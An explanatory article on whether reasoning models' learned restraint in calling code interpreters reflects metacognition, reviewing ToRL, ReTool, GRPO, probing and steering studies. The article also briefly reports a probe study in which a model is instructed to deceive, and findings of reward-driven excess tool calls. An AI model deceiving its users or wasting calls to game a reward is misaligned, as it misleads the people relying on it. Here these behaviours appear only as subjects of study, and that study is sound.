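# Self-regulated tool use and metacognition in reasoning models

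## Language models, code tools and the question of self-monitoring

An AI system shows self-regulated tool use when it uses an outside program, such as a calculator or a code interpreter, on some problems and not others, without being told which. Metacognition, a term from psychology, is the monitoring and control of one's own cognition. Research on mathematical problem-solving has linked the two ideas. In *ToRL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) reported that language models wrote useless code less often as training went on, without being instructed to, and took this to suggest "an emerging form of metacognition about tool utility".

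Other researchers also describe tool use in terms of metacognition. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ReTool*, saw "early signs of metacognitive control" in models that revise their own reasoning, and *Act Wisely* (2026) describes habitually calling unnecessary tools as a "meta-cognitive deficit". *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that such calls can lower a model's performance on tasks it already does well alone. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that a model without awareness of its own uncertainty cannot determine when to call a tool, and so will call too often or too rarely. Most of the dispute is about whether a model might instead call tools at the right moments because it has learned a few reliable rules about problems, in which case good tool use would not prove awareness.

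### From text to running code

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. The software around it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Training changes the model's policy, which is the set of probabilities it gives to possible next tokens after any given text.

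A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to reason at length in writing before it answers. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on problems with checkable answers. Over training, its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school contest, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and its reasoning grew longer and came to include checks and alternative approaches. Its more polished successor, DeepSeek-R1, could not use calculators or other tools, so it had to do all its arithmetic in text.

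To multiply 4,837 by 926 in text, a model might write that 4,837 × 900 is 4,353,300, that 4,837 × 26 is 125,762, and that the two add up to 4,479,062. The model generates these figures as tokens, like any other text, and one wrong digit makes the answer wrong. With a code interpreter, which runs code and returns the printed output, the model can write `print(4837 * 926)` and copy the result, 4479062.

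In Li and colleagues' setup, software around the model runs the code. When the model writes the marker that closes a block of code, this software pauses the writing, extracts the block and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a crash can do no damage. It then inserts the output into the text, which the model reads as it continues. If the code fails, the software inserts the last line of the error message instead, and the model may use it to write a corrected version. Each such handover of code is a tool call, and solving a problem by alternating written reasoning with tool calls is tool-integrated reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the surrounding software the harness and defines an agent as the model plus its harness. The harness can also limit or block tool calls, and that restraint would not count as the model's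 own.

Something has to make the model start writing code. Li and colleagues prompted their model to combine reasoning in natural language with programs. Feng and colleagues first trained theirs on worked solutions in which code snippets had replaced the hand calculations.

The technique has since become very effective. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) uses a sandbox that keeps variables from one call to the next, so later code can build on earlier results. It reports that GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7 each scored 99.2 percent on the 2025 AIME with a code tool. GPT-OSS-120B called the tool on 99.7 percent of problems and MiniMax-M2.7 on 66.4 percent, so how often a model calls its tool is a poor guide to its accuracy.

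### Training on the final answer

Reinforcement learning updates a policy based on the scores its attempts receive. With an outcome reward, the score depends only on whether the final answer is correct. ToRL (in its standard runs) and ReTool both give 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Intermediate steps receive no scores of their own, so no tool call is marked as useful or useless. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) explores both outcome reward and process supervision, which scores each step.

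*DeepSeekMath* also introduced the training method that Li and colleagues used, group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each problem the model writes a group of attempts, 16 in ToRL. GRPO scores them all, compares each score with the group's average, and makes the text of above-average attempts more likely and the text of below-average attempts less likely. The size of the push, called the advantage, is

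advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts at a problem are correct. The average score is then −0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.87, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token the model wrote in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to a pointless program. A pointless program in a correct attempt therefore becomes more likely, at least on that occasion. If all 16 attempts succeed, or all 16 fail, no attempt differs from the average and the scores do not change the policy. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lists the computing power wasted on such groups among GRPO's known weaknesses.

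Both ToRL and ReTool exclude the interpreter's output from the loss calculation, so training acts only on what the model writes. ToRL does this to keep the model from memorising particular outputs.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual explanation for sensible tool use, which is that a model learns to use tools strategically because tool use raises its chance of a correct result. This explains which behaviour is rewarded but not what the model has learned, since quite different policies could earn the same reward.

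### Reading and changing a model's internal state

Researchers can look inside the model to tell such policies apart. For each token, every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from those numbers. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), researchers made each model answer without tools, labelled the tasks it failed as tool-necessary, and trained a probe to predict the label from the activations just before the model began to write.

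A probe that predicts a property well shows that the model's activations contain information about it, but not that the model uses that information. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that a probe may have learned something that merely correlates with the property, and that later layers may never use the information. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested how much probe features affect a model's answers in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They took a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, broke the model's activations into thousands of component features, and deleted some of them while the model, instructed to deceive, answered "True" or "False" to factual statements. Deleting features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's answer flipped 13 to 27 percent of answers, depending on how many they deleted. Deleting features that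 only the probe relied on flipped 6 percent, and deleting randomly chosen features flipped 1 percent.

Steering tests more directly whether a model uses the information in its activations. The researcher picks a direction in activation space, often the average difference between activations for two behaviours, and adds a multiple of it while the model runs. Activation *h* becomes *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the direction and α sets the strength. If a "tool needed" direction makes the model write code on problems it would otherwise have answered in text, the direction has some causal influence on tool calls. But Barez and colleagues point out that steering can disturb several things at once, and that a direction that works on one task may fail on another. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that combining readout with steering is a stronger test than either alone.

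### Monitoring and control

Psychologists describe what such tests would measure as monitoring and control. When someone works out 4,837 × 926 on paper, suspects they have carried a digit wrongly, and reaches for a calculator, forming the suspicion is monitoring and acting on it is control. People face choices of this kind all the time. As *Switching between different cognitive strategies induces switch costs* describes, they can do arithmetic by calculating mentally, recalling the answer, using a calculator or asking somebody else, and they have to choose one of these for the problem at hand.

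The terms "monitoring" and "control" come from a framework that the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens proposed in 1990. They distinguished an object level, which does the task, from a meta level, which keeps a model of how the task is going. Monitoring gives the meta level information about the task, and control uses the meta level to start, continue or end work on it. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) recounts one of their cases, in which a rapid feeling of knowing determines whether a person begins to search memory.

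Monitoring and control can occur separately, and *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) bases its tests of language models on this point. A pupil who feels uneasy about the answer to a multiplication but hands it in anyway is monitoring without control. Another pupil may use a calculator whenever a number has more than three digits, however she feels about the sum, which is control without monitoring. If the exercises with long numbers are exactly the ones she would get wrong, she will press the same buttons as a classmate who uses the calculator when he has doubts, and a teacher who sees only the buttons cannot tell them apart.

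### The inference in five premises

The move from a decline in useless code to metacognition looks like a single step, but it takes five:

1. Over training, the model came to write less useless code, and nobody instructed it to.
2. The model itself does the regulating, at the time when it works on a problem.
3. A signal about the model's own state guides the regulating, and not surface cues, which are features that anyone can read off the problem.
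4. Guidance by such a signal is metacognition.
5. What this metacognition is about is the model's own tools.

Each of these can fail separately, and for its own kind of reason.

Counting is enough to show the decline in useless code, but the decline is interesting only if nothing in the set-up encouraged it. *Act Wisely* describes a penalty on excessive tool use as a common addition to the reward. Where the reward includes one, a fall in tool calls is what the developers trained for.

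Even if the decline is real and nobody asked for it, all the regulation may have happened during training. In an idealised analysis in *PRIOR* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), outcome reward alone makes tool use more frequent when attempts with tools succeed more often than attempts without, and less frequent when they do not. A model that learns a lower general tendency to write code in this way need not adjust anything while it works on a problem.

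A trained model might, however, vary its use of code between problems based only on the length of the numbers. Such a rule would handle 4,837 × 926 well without any information about the model. The third premise requires something closer to the notion of need in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026), which depends on whether a particular model consistently gets the answer right over repeated runs without tools. Two models can differ on that for the same multiplication. The right kind of signal can also be present without affecting behavior. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* found that the need for a tool could be read from the activations of all six models it tested, even where a model failed to act on it.

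The fourth premise depends on what "metacognition" means, which measurement alone cannot settle. A model's activations might register a near tie between two candidates for the next digit, and that near tie might make the model more likely to write code. Some accounts already count this as metacognition, while others require a metarepresentation, which is a representation of a mental state as a mental state, such as "I do not know this product".

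The signal may reflect a model's doubt about its own ability without reflecting any judgement of the tool, just as a person can doubt their multiplication without knowing whether their calculator works. *To Call or Not to Call* separates a model's need for help from the usefulness of the tool. It found that the need a model reports does not reliably predict its calls. GPT-5.5, for example, sometimes called a tool after reporting that it needed none. If a model's self-regulation concerned its tools, it should change when the tools do. A model connected to an interpreter that often returns wrong results should come to call it less, even if its own arithmetic has not improved.

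## What the ToRL experiment observed when useless code declined

The evidence for the first premise, that useless code declines without instruction (code suppression, for short), is two curves that Li and colleagues plotted over training. Both curves rise, as the premise requires. But they measure something narrower than usefulness in the everyday sense, and one depends heavily on a limit that Li and colleagues set to save time.

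### The training set-up

Li and colleagues began with two base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math series, one with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 7 billion. A base model has learned to predict text but has not been further trained to follow instructions. Most earlier projects had begun by showing worked examples of tool use to their models. Li and colleagues skipped that step because they wanted each model to find its own way of using the tool.

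The ToRL researchers took their problems from three public collections of competition mathematics. Removing proofs and questions with hard-to-check answers left 75,149 problems, from which they selected 28,740 with a balanced spread of difficulty. The prompt for every problem included an instruction to write programs, so the model did not have to discover that it could write code. But the prompt included no advice on when code is worth writing, and the standard runs rewarded only correct answers.

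In the standard runs, Li and colleagues also limited each response to one executed tool call to keep training fast, because the processors that train the model sit partly idle while the sandbox runs a program. An average training step took 118 seconds without tool calls, 237 seconds with a cap of one and 288 seconds with a cap of two. Once a response had used its call, the software ignored any further code, however good, and the model had to finish in text.

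The trained 7B model solved 13 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME (43.3 percent). Reinforcement learning without the interpreter gave a score 14 percentage points lower. Alibaba's own tool-using version of the same base model, under the same cap of one call, reached 26.7 percent.

### More code, and more of it working

Over the first 100 training steps, the share of responses containing code rose from 40 to 80 percent, so code use grew overall even if useless code declined. The share of executed programs that ran without an error also rose, and it was higher in correct responses.

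Some of this increase might have happened without any interpreter. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of the two base models in ToRL, without giving it any way to run code. Before any reinforcement learning, 65 percent of its answers to a standard set of 500 problems already contained reasoning written in Python. These answers were right 60.9 percent of the time, against 28.0 percent for the rest. Shao and colleagues then trained the model with GRPO on deliberately bad rewards. One was random, and another rewarded only wrong answers. The share of answers containing Python still rose to around 90 percent.

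The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to a bias in GRPO that amplifies habits from earlier training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) leaves open whether the accuracy gains under random rewards came from this bias, from the model having seen the test problems before, or simply from the model being strong.

Li and colleagues' model started from a lower level of code use, with a different prompt and different problems, so the two increases are not directly comparable. Still, a doubling of code use in a Qwen2.5-Math model is weak evidence that the model had learned what an interpreter is useful for. The doubling also does not explain why a growing share of the code counted as effective, which is the part of the result that bears on metacognition.

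### What counted as effective code

Li and colleagues measured effectiveness with two shares:

- The executed share is the proportion of the model's code that the interpreter successfully ran. Code past the cap did not run, so it lowers this share.
- The before-answer share is the proportion of code that the model wrote before giving its final answer. Code that it wrote afterwards, only to check the answer, lowers this share.

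(The wording of the first definition could also mean that code past the cap drops out of the calculation altogether. But then the measure would largely repeat the separate curve for programs that run without errors.)

Both shares rose during training, and Li and colleagues concluded that the model "identifies and reduces the generation of ineffective code". However, a share can improve while the amount of useless code stays the same. Suppose that, early in training, 40 of 100 responses contain code, with two blocks each. The software runs only the first block in each response, so 40 of 80 blocks run, or 50 percent. Later, 80 of 100 responses contain code, with an average of 1.5 blocks each, so 80 of 120 blocks run, or 67 percent. The share has risen by 17 points, but the model still writes 40 blocks that never run. Li and colleagues published shares, not counts, so their figures do not show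 whether the amount of useless code fell.

In ReTool, the number of unhelpful code snippets grew more than eightfold after reinforcement learning, although their share fell by three percentage points. For the 2026 conference version of their paper, Feng and colleagues collected every snippet their model wrote on the 2024 AIME before and after training, and used another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, to judge whether each had helped to solve the problem. Before training, 65 of 471 snippets (13.8 percent) were unhelpful, compared with 542 of 5,010 (10.8 percent) afterward. The fall in the share is only about two standard errors, and that calculation treats every snippet as an independent observation, which snippets from the same response are not.

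The ToRL curves could also have risen without any self-monitoring. A model that always wrote exactly one working block of code before answering would score 100 percent on both shares, without needing any information about the problem or its own abilities. As training moved a model closer to this habit, both curves would rise just as they did. With a cap of one, outcome reward could favour this habit. Raising the cap would help to show whether the model had merely fitted its behaviour to the limit. Li and colleagues trained the 1.5B model with a cap of two, and its average accuracy improved by about 2 points, but they reported only accuracy and speed for that run, not the effective-code shares.

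Neither share depends on whether the program was needed. A program that adds 2 and 2 counts as effective on both measures if it runs and comes before the answer. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, use a stricter standard. They assume that each question has a minimum number of tool calls that a given model needs to answer it correctly, and they count every call beyond that as unnecessary. By that standard, a model that wrote one program for every problem would waste a call whenever it could have reached the right answer in text.

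### Is checking an answer ineffective?

The way the before-answer share treats checking is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. One of the behaviours that Li and colleagues praise is what they call reflection. In their example, three people divide twelve balls numbered 1 to 12. Reasoning in text, the model concluded that one person's remaining balls were 2, 10 and 13, although there is no ball 13. It then wrote a program to verify this solution, got 3, 10 and 12 from the interpreter, and corrected its answer.

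If "final answer" means the corrected one, this program came before it and counts as effective. But if the first answer had been right, the program would have confirmed it and the model could have stopped there, so the same check would have come after the final answer and counted as ineffective. A check is valuable because it might find a mistake, and its result is unknown until it runs.

Checking an answer one doubts is also a standard example of monitoring and control. If the model stopped making such checks as training went on, the before-answer share would rise, and the curve would make a loss of self-monitoring look like better self-regulation.

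The measure can be defended because, when responses are capped at one call, the software will not run a checking program written after that call. It would be sensible for the model to stop writing those. But a checking program that is the response's first and only call does run, and it can catch an error. The curve does not separate the two kinds, so it cannot show which became rarer.

### Whether anything asked for the change

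In a separate run with the 1.5B model, Li and colleagues tried to encourage better code directly by taking 0.5 off the reward of any response containing code that failed to run. Correctness still mattered most, since a right answer with broken code earned 0.5 and a wrong answer with working code earned −1. The penalty did not improve accuracy. Li and colleagues suspect that it led the model to write overly simple programs, which seldom fail but are less able to solve hard problems. They did not report whether the programs had become simpler.

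The test is useful for the first premise mainly because it implies that the standard runs had no such penalty, so their reward gave no separate credit for code that worked. The prompt didn't mention waste either, so in that sense nobody asked for the change. But the paper's explanation describes a model that fails less often in a crude way, without getting better at judging when a program will help. If the explanation is right that this can happen, a rising success rate for code is not by itself a sign of good judgement.

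The cap is harder to set aside. It made any second block of code useless, though it was neither an instruction nor a reward, and the executed share largely reflects how many such blocks the model wrote. A decline in them would show that the model had adapted to a restriction of the training environment. That would be a real but modest change in behaviour that nobody spelled out.

The claim about metacognition is also modest. Li and colleagues hedge it with "suggesting" and "emerging". They do not define metacognition or propose a test for it, and they do not use the word when they present the curves. The verb "identifies" is arguably bolder, because a model can write fewer second blocks without having identified anything about them.

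### ReTool's claim about self-correction

Feng and colleagues base their own claims about metacognition mostly on what happens after a program fails. They report that their model, the larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, learned to repair broken code without training data made for that purpose, and that this "suggests that reinforcement learning can foster metacognitive capabilities".

In the original version of April 2025, the only evidence for this was one example. The problem was to count the amounts of money for which a simple method of making change uses the fewest possible coins. The model wrote a program that used a function, `greedy`, that it had not defined in that code block. The interpreter returned an error naming the missing function. The model then wrote "Oops, the functions need to be defined in the same scope" and produced a complete program that ran.

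Feng and colleagues measured many other things in that version. By the end of training, nearly 98 percent of responses contained code, programs were almost five times as long as before, and the first program came earlier in the response. Responses as a whole were about 40 percent shorter. None of these figures is a count of corrections. Among responses that ended in a wrong answer, the share whose last program ran without error fell during training. Any improvement in the model's ability to repair its code did not show up there, although longer programs may also have been harder to repair.

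The conference version adds a count of words such as "oops", "wait" or "correcting" that appear between a failed block of code and the next one. Their frequency peaked early in training, then fell and levelled off. Feng and colleagues attribute the decline to the model writing better code, which leaves less to correct. This is plausible, but the count misses repairs that the model makes without comment, and it includes any "wait" that leads to the same mistake again. The share of failed programs that were followed by a working one would better show whether the model improved at recovering from errors.

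It is also unclear how much of the behaviour was new. Before reinforcement learning, Feng and colleagues used worked solutions prepared by a language model, which they had instructed to leave unsuccessful attempts in place. These solutions could therefore have contained many false starts and recoveries, even if none involved broken code. One solution they show from before reinforcement learning includes the line "Wait, no. Let me recompute each equation properly." Since the model already wrote this about its algebra, writing "Oops" about its code was only a small change.

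Li and colleagues show a similar case where the model fixed a program for evaluating a polynomial after a type error. The model called the interpreter on both the broken and the repaired program, so the example must come from a run with a higher cap on calls, unless failed calls did not count towards it. In both papers' examples, the interpreter detected the fault and described it in an error message. Using that message takes skill, but the model did not have to notice the fault on its own.

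### Later experiments

As of January 2026, the public record of Li and colleagues' paper listed only the original version of 30 March 2025, so there was no revised analysis of the effective-code curves. The closest independent experiment is *Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025), which also used outcome rewards to train models to write code for mathematics. It started from general-purpose Qwen2.5 base models, on the grounds that existing tool skills make it harder to see what reinforcement learning contributes. Its caps on tool calls ranged from 2 to 20.

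Code use in these models first dipped and then rose. More than 90 percent of the correct responses that used code ran it only once, even where the cap allowed more. *Agent RL Scaling Law* attributes this to poor rewards for early attempts at several calls, where the code was bad, after which the models settled on a single good call. The 90 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's own results table, where a column headed "code ratio", which the paper does not define, shows 3.49 for a 7B model with a cap of 20. If the figure holds, though, a cap of one cannot be the only reason models learn to write a single block. The finding also makes a simple habit of writing one block per problem a more plausible alternative explanation to self-monitoring, because models seem to pick up the habit even when they are free to write more.

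In other experiments, the number of calls went up. *CoRT* (2025) tracked two differently prepared models through reinforcement learning. The average number of code blocks per response fell from 4.4 to about 3.5 in one model and rose from 1.9 to about 2.7 in the other. Both used code in a growing share of their responses. Together, the results look more like models moving towards a similar middle level than like a model learning to use less code.

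*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) found a much steeper rise. During reinforcement learning with checkable answers, Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per problem. To judge whether the extra calls were reasonable, the researchers estimated the most calls a correct solution could need, and the trained models consistently exceeded it. Smaller models increased their tool use especially fast.

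Wang and colleagues also argue that rewarding only correct answers often leads to excessive tool calls. When they gave correct answers a higher reward for using fewer calls, calls fell by up to 68.3 percent, with comparable accuracy. Their experiments covered search engines as well as code, and included models from the same Qwen2.5-Math family that Li and colleagues used. So training that rewards only correctness can leave a great deal of unnecessary tool use that an explicit incentive can remove.

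These studies count calls, whereas Li and colleagues measured what share of the code was effective. The results do not strictly contradict each other, because a model could make more calls and still waste a smaller share of them. But these studies make it unlikely that training on final answers generally suppresses code use. An explanation of ToRL's curves should also explain why the same kind of reward, with other starting models and other limits, produces more calls than the problems need.

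## How reward can remove useless code without any self-monitoring

Useless code can become rarer because training changes the policy between attempts, or because the trained model refrains from writing it during an attempt. The second premise holds only if the model itself regulates its use of code while working on a problem.

Suppose a model tosses a weighted coin before each problem and writes a program if it lands heads. If training lowered the chance of heads from 80 to 20 percent, a plot of code use would show a steady and perhaps sensible decline, even though only the training procedure had regulated code use. The effective-code curves in ToRL average over many problems, so they cannot rule out that the model chooses at random in this way.

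### The selection equation

Hu and colleagues worked out what outcome reward does to tool use in an idealised case. Take a single question. The model could produce many different complete attempts at it, some with tool calls and some without, and its policy gives each one a probability *p*. Let *R* be 1 if an attempt ends in the correct answer and 0 if it does not, and let *A* be the model's average success rate on the question. In the idealised version of training, the probability of each attempt changes at the rate

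rate of change of *p* = *p*(*R* − *A*).

Correct attempts gain probability and wrong ones lose it, in proportion to the probability they already have. This is the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe populations in which some types leave more offspring than others. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning researchers can read the equation as a policy update made in extremely small steps.

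Now let *I* be the share of attempts that call a tool at least once, *C* the success rate of those attempts, and *D* the success rate of attempts without tools. Adding up the changes over all attempts that use a tool gives

rate of change of *I* = *IC* − *AI* = *I*(*C* − *A*).

The average success rate is a mixture of the two kinds of attempt, *A* = *IC* + (1 − *I*)*D*. It follows that *C* − *A* = (1 − *I*)(*C* − *D*), and so

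rate of change of *I* = *I*(1 − *I*)(*C* − *D*).

The sign of *C* − *D* determines whether tool use grows or shrinks, and the factor *I*(1 − *I*) affects how fast. This factor is largest when half the attempts use a tool. It is close to zero when nearly all or nearly none do, because training then has few attempts of the less common kind to compare with the rest.

Suppose a model calls a tool in half of its attempts at a question, and is right in 40 percent of those and 60 percent of the rest. Tool use then starts to change at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.05 per unit of training time. The decline slows during training because both success rates approach 100 percent, which closes the gap between them. Out of 100 attempts at the start, 20 are correct with a tool, 30 are correct without one, and 50 are wrong. Training multiplies the probability of every correct attempt by the same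 factor, so the ratio of 20 to 30 stays the same while the probability of a wrong attempt falls towards zero. Tool use therefore settles at 20 out of 50, or 40 percent.

This derivation does not involve the model's assessment of itself. *C* and *D* are success rates, which the model does not need to know. The training procedure only needs to sample attempts and check their answers. The result would also hold for a program that drew its attempts at random from a fixed list.

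The same algebra applies to any division of attempts into two groups, such as those with and without a second block of code, so it also shows which useless code outcome reward can remove. The reward makes code rarer only when that code is associated with failure. An unnecessary but harmless program does not change the success rate, so *C* equals *D* and the reward does not discourage the program. This is consistent with the experiments in which models trained on final answers kept making more calls than their problems needed.

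Selection can also increase tool use. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) tested reinforcement learning on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver uses arithmetic to reach a target number. Training raised the average number of working tool calls per attempt from below one to about one, and accuracy also rose.

The equation simplifies real training. Hu and colleagues note that their update is not exactly GRPO, and *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) makes a similar point about the replicator equation in general. Ordinary gradient ascent, which is closer to what training software does, follows a different equation but also shifts probability towards attempts that score better. The predicted direction of change is therefore more reliable than a predicted figure like 40 percent.

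### Three starting points and one training recipe

Hu and colleagues also ran an experiment, in a setting quite different from ToRL's. Their model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, answered questions about images such as charts and geometry diagrams. It could use one tool to enlarge part of an image and another to run Python code.

The researchers first fine-tuned three copies of the model, each on a different set of 2,000 worked examples. In each set, 1,500 examples used tools and 500 did not. The examples with tools contained one call each in the Low set, two or three in the Medium set, and at least four in the High set. All three copies then went through the same reinforcement learning, with the same questions in the same order and a reward only for correct final answers.

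| Starting examples | Questions with a tool call, before and after | Accuracy after | Effect of tool access on accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 67.7% → 75.0% | 67.7% | −0.3 → 0.0 points |
| Medium | 58.5% → 20.8% | 67.7% | −14.7 → −2.9 points |
| High | 50.6% → 5.4% | 66.2% | −20.1 → −2.7 points |

The three models ended up about equally accurate, but one called a tool on three quarters of the questions and another on one in twenty. The last column compares each model's accuracy on the same questions with and without tools. Before reinforcement learning, access to tools made the Medium and High models much less accurate, and these were the models whose tool use fell. The Low model did about equally well either way, and its tool use rose slightly. This suggests that tool use fell because the tools hurt accuracy, though someone who saw only the High model might well conclude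 that it had learned to rely on itself.

This is roughly what the equation predicts, though the effect of tool access is not the same as *C* − *D*. Each model chose which questions to use tools on, and Hu and colleagues warn against reading the accuracy of those attempts as the benefit of the tool. The prompt for all three models also included an instruction to use tools "only when they are genuinely helpful". That cannot explain why the models diverged, but it means the restraint was partly instructed.

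If the High model had become better at judging when it needed help, its remaining calls should have been better chosen. Hu and colleagues had another language model, GPT-6.1-Sol, judge whether the first call was justified in a sample of attempts. The share of justified first calls rose from 31.2 to 62.5 percent during reinforcement learning on the MathVista benchmark, but fell from 28.1 to 18.2 percent on WeMath. The samples were probably small, since most of the percentages in this comparison are multiples of 1/32. Still, the mixed result gives little reason to think that fewer calls meant better judgement.

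The High model's tool use fell further than the equation allows. A rough check is to treat the whole test as a single question and use the model's accuracy without tools to approximate *D*. The starting figures then imply that *C* was about 24 percent and that tool use should have levelled off at about 28 percent. Instead, it fell to 5.4 percent, and to 0.1 percent in a longer run. Differences between real and idealised updates may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that the equation treats each question separately, whereas a network uses the same weights for all of them. If calls fail on many questions, training can discourage them even on questions where they would have helped.

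Hu and colleagues attribute the collapse to how little reasoning the High examples contained before each call, an average of 161 tokens compared with 623 in the Low set, which taught the model to make badly planned calls. When they kept only the High examples with the most reasoning before each call, the model gained 1.2 points from tool access after reinforcement learning. Its tool use first fell from 58 percent to 3 percent and later recovered to 19 percent. Under the equation, tool use on a single question cannot reverse direction like this, because *C* − *D* never changes sign. The recovery must come from tool use moving in different directions on different questions, or from some effect of training that the equation leaves out.

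### From trained questions to new ones

The strict coin-tossing model is probably too simple for most trained models. In *AdaTIR*, Fang and Sun (2026) trained a 7B model with ordinary GRPO as a baseline for their own method. This baseline averaged 0.83 tool calls per problem on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 2.02 on the 2024 AIME. The weights were the same in both cases, so the difference arose while the model was working. But this is weaker evidence of regulation than it looks, because harder problems usually take longer solutions, and a model with a fixed chance of writing code at each step would make more calls in a longer solution.

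Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Learning Autonomous Code Integration for Math Language Models*. They measured how often a model used code on each question as reinforcement learning went on. The model came to use code almost always on some questions and almost never on others, which could not happen if it used code with the same probability on every question. Wang, Li and colleagues regard this pattern as a weakness because the model stops exploring alternatives, but it does suggest that the model's behaviour had come to depend on the question. On a modest reading of the second premise, that dependence is enough for regulation at run time.

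The selection equation does not settle what the model responds to. It describes a question on which training has already compared attempts, but a model in use gets questions on which nobody has measured its success with and without tools. To generalise to these, it could use surface cues or a signal about its own chances of success. Both earn the same reward if they lead to the same calls on the training questions.

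Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, show that rewarding a model on one kind of prompt can change its behaviour on another. They fine-tuned a small model, Google's Gemma 3 1B, to act as a mixture of two characters. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions correctly if the prompt began with "Distribution: A" and refused if it began with "Distribution: B". "Bob" did the opposite. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning only to questions with label A. Accuracy on these rose from 40 to 63 percent, but on the same questions with label B it fell from 40 percent to zero. The training had favoured Alice, so the model also refused questions with label B, although no reward had applied to those refusals.

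The set-up is deliberately artificial, but the mathematics behind it is relevant to tool use. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that under ordinary gradient ascent, if two policies both earn the highest reward, the one that starts out more common keeps extending its lead over the other. So if a rule about surface cues and a policy based on self-monitoring would both earn the highest reward, which one the model ends up using may depend on its habits before training.

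Reward could still produce self-monitoring without explicitly including it, just as natural selection produced eyes without a term for eyesight. It could favour a signal about the model's own ability where surface cues are misleading, for example on problems that look easy but that this model tends to get wrong. A model that called the tool on those problems would score higher than one that relied on surface cues. However, reward could only reinforce such a signal if the signal already influenced some of the model's attempts.

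Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, show that training on outcomes can at least produce a predictor of a model's own success. They added a critic to the model, a small network that estimates the chance of a correct final answer, and trained it on the results of the model's own attempts. The critic's estimate at the start of a question separated questions the 7B model could answer without tools from those it could not, with an AUC of 0.93. In a random pair with one question of each kind, the one answerable without tools gets the higher estimate 93 percent of the time.

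During training, each step of an attempt received credit according to how much it changed the critic's estimate. A useful search raised the estimate and received positive credit, while a needless search on an easy question barely changed it and received almost none. On questions it could answer without tools, the resulting model used them 53 percent less often than a strong comparison model trained without this step-by-step credit, and it was more accurate.

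The result makes it more plausible that reward can build self-monitoring, but it is not an example of it. The critic assigns credit during training and does not decide when the finished model calls a tool. However, it shares most of its layers with the model, so the information may well reach those decisions. The critic may also have recognised types of question. Working alone, the 7B model failed to answer 3 percent of questions in GSM8K and 93 percent in MuSiQue, a set of multi-step factual questions. When sets differ this much, the type of question is already a good clue to whether the model will need help.

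### Systems trained to hold back

Several groups have trained models to use tools sparingly, and some describe the goal as metacognition. Their methods differ mainly in what determines, during training, whether a tool was necessary.

*SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) used another language model, GPT-4o, to break questions into steps, mark the steps that needed a tool, and write a justification for each decision. Five models were then trained to imitate the results. On average, tool use fell by 24 percent and performance rose by 37 percent, but the results varied widely. On mathematics, Mistral-7B went from 3.9 calls per problem to 0.6 and became more accurate. The larger Mistral-Small also made fewer calls, but its accuracy fell by about 6 points. On tasks where the user's wishes were unclear, and asking the user counted as a tool call, four of the five models made more calls than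 before.

All five models learned from the same kind of demonstrations, although their abilities differed widely. Without tools, Mistral-7B solved 17 percent of the mathematics problems and Llama-3.1-70B solved 70 percent. One set of marks showing which steps need a tool cannot describe the limits of both. The models could learn from these marks which kinds of step usually need a tool, but not which steps were beyond their own abilities.

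Qian and colleagues also checked a trained model's confidence on 50 sampled decisions between reasoning and using a tool. The model gave higher probability to its correct choices than to its incorrect ones. A model following a rule about which kinds of step need a tool would probably show the same pattern, since it would be more confident in clear cases. Qian and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that language models "lack self-monitoring" and rely on external or data-driven cues.

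AutoCode, a method from Wang, Li and colleagues, comes closer to measuring what a particular model can do. For each training problem, it runs the model several times with code and several times without, and estimates the success rate of each option. It then gives each option a weight that increases with both its success rate and how likely the model currently is to choose it, and trains the model towards the option with the greater weight.

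AutoCode raised a 7B model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 60.4 to 71.4 percent. The starting score was for the model without code, so the gain includes the benefit of having an interpreter at all. The trained model's choices between code and text are more telling. It chose the better option in 89.5 percent of cases, while existing models that could use both were close to 50 percent, the rate expected from random choice. The researchers determined the better option by forcing the model to use each and seeing which worked.

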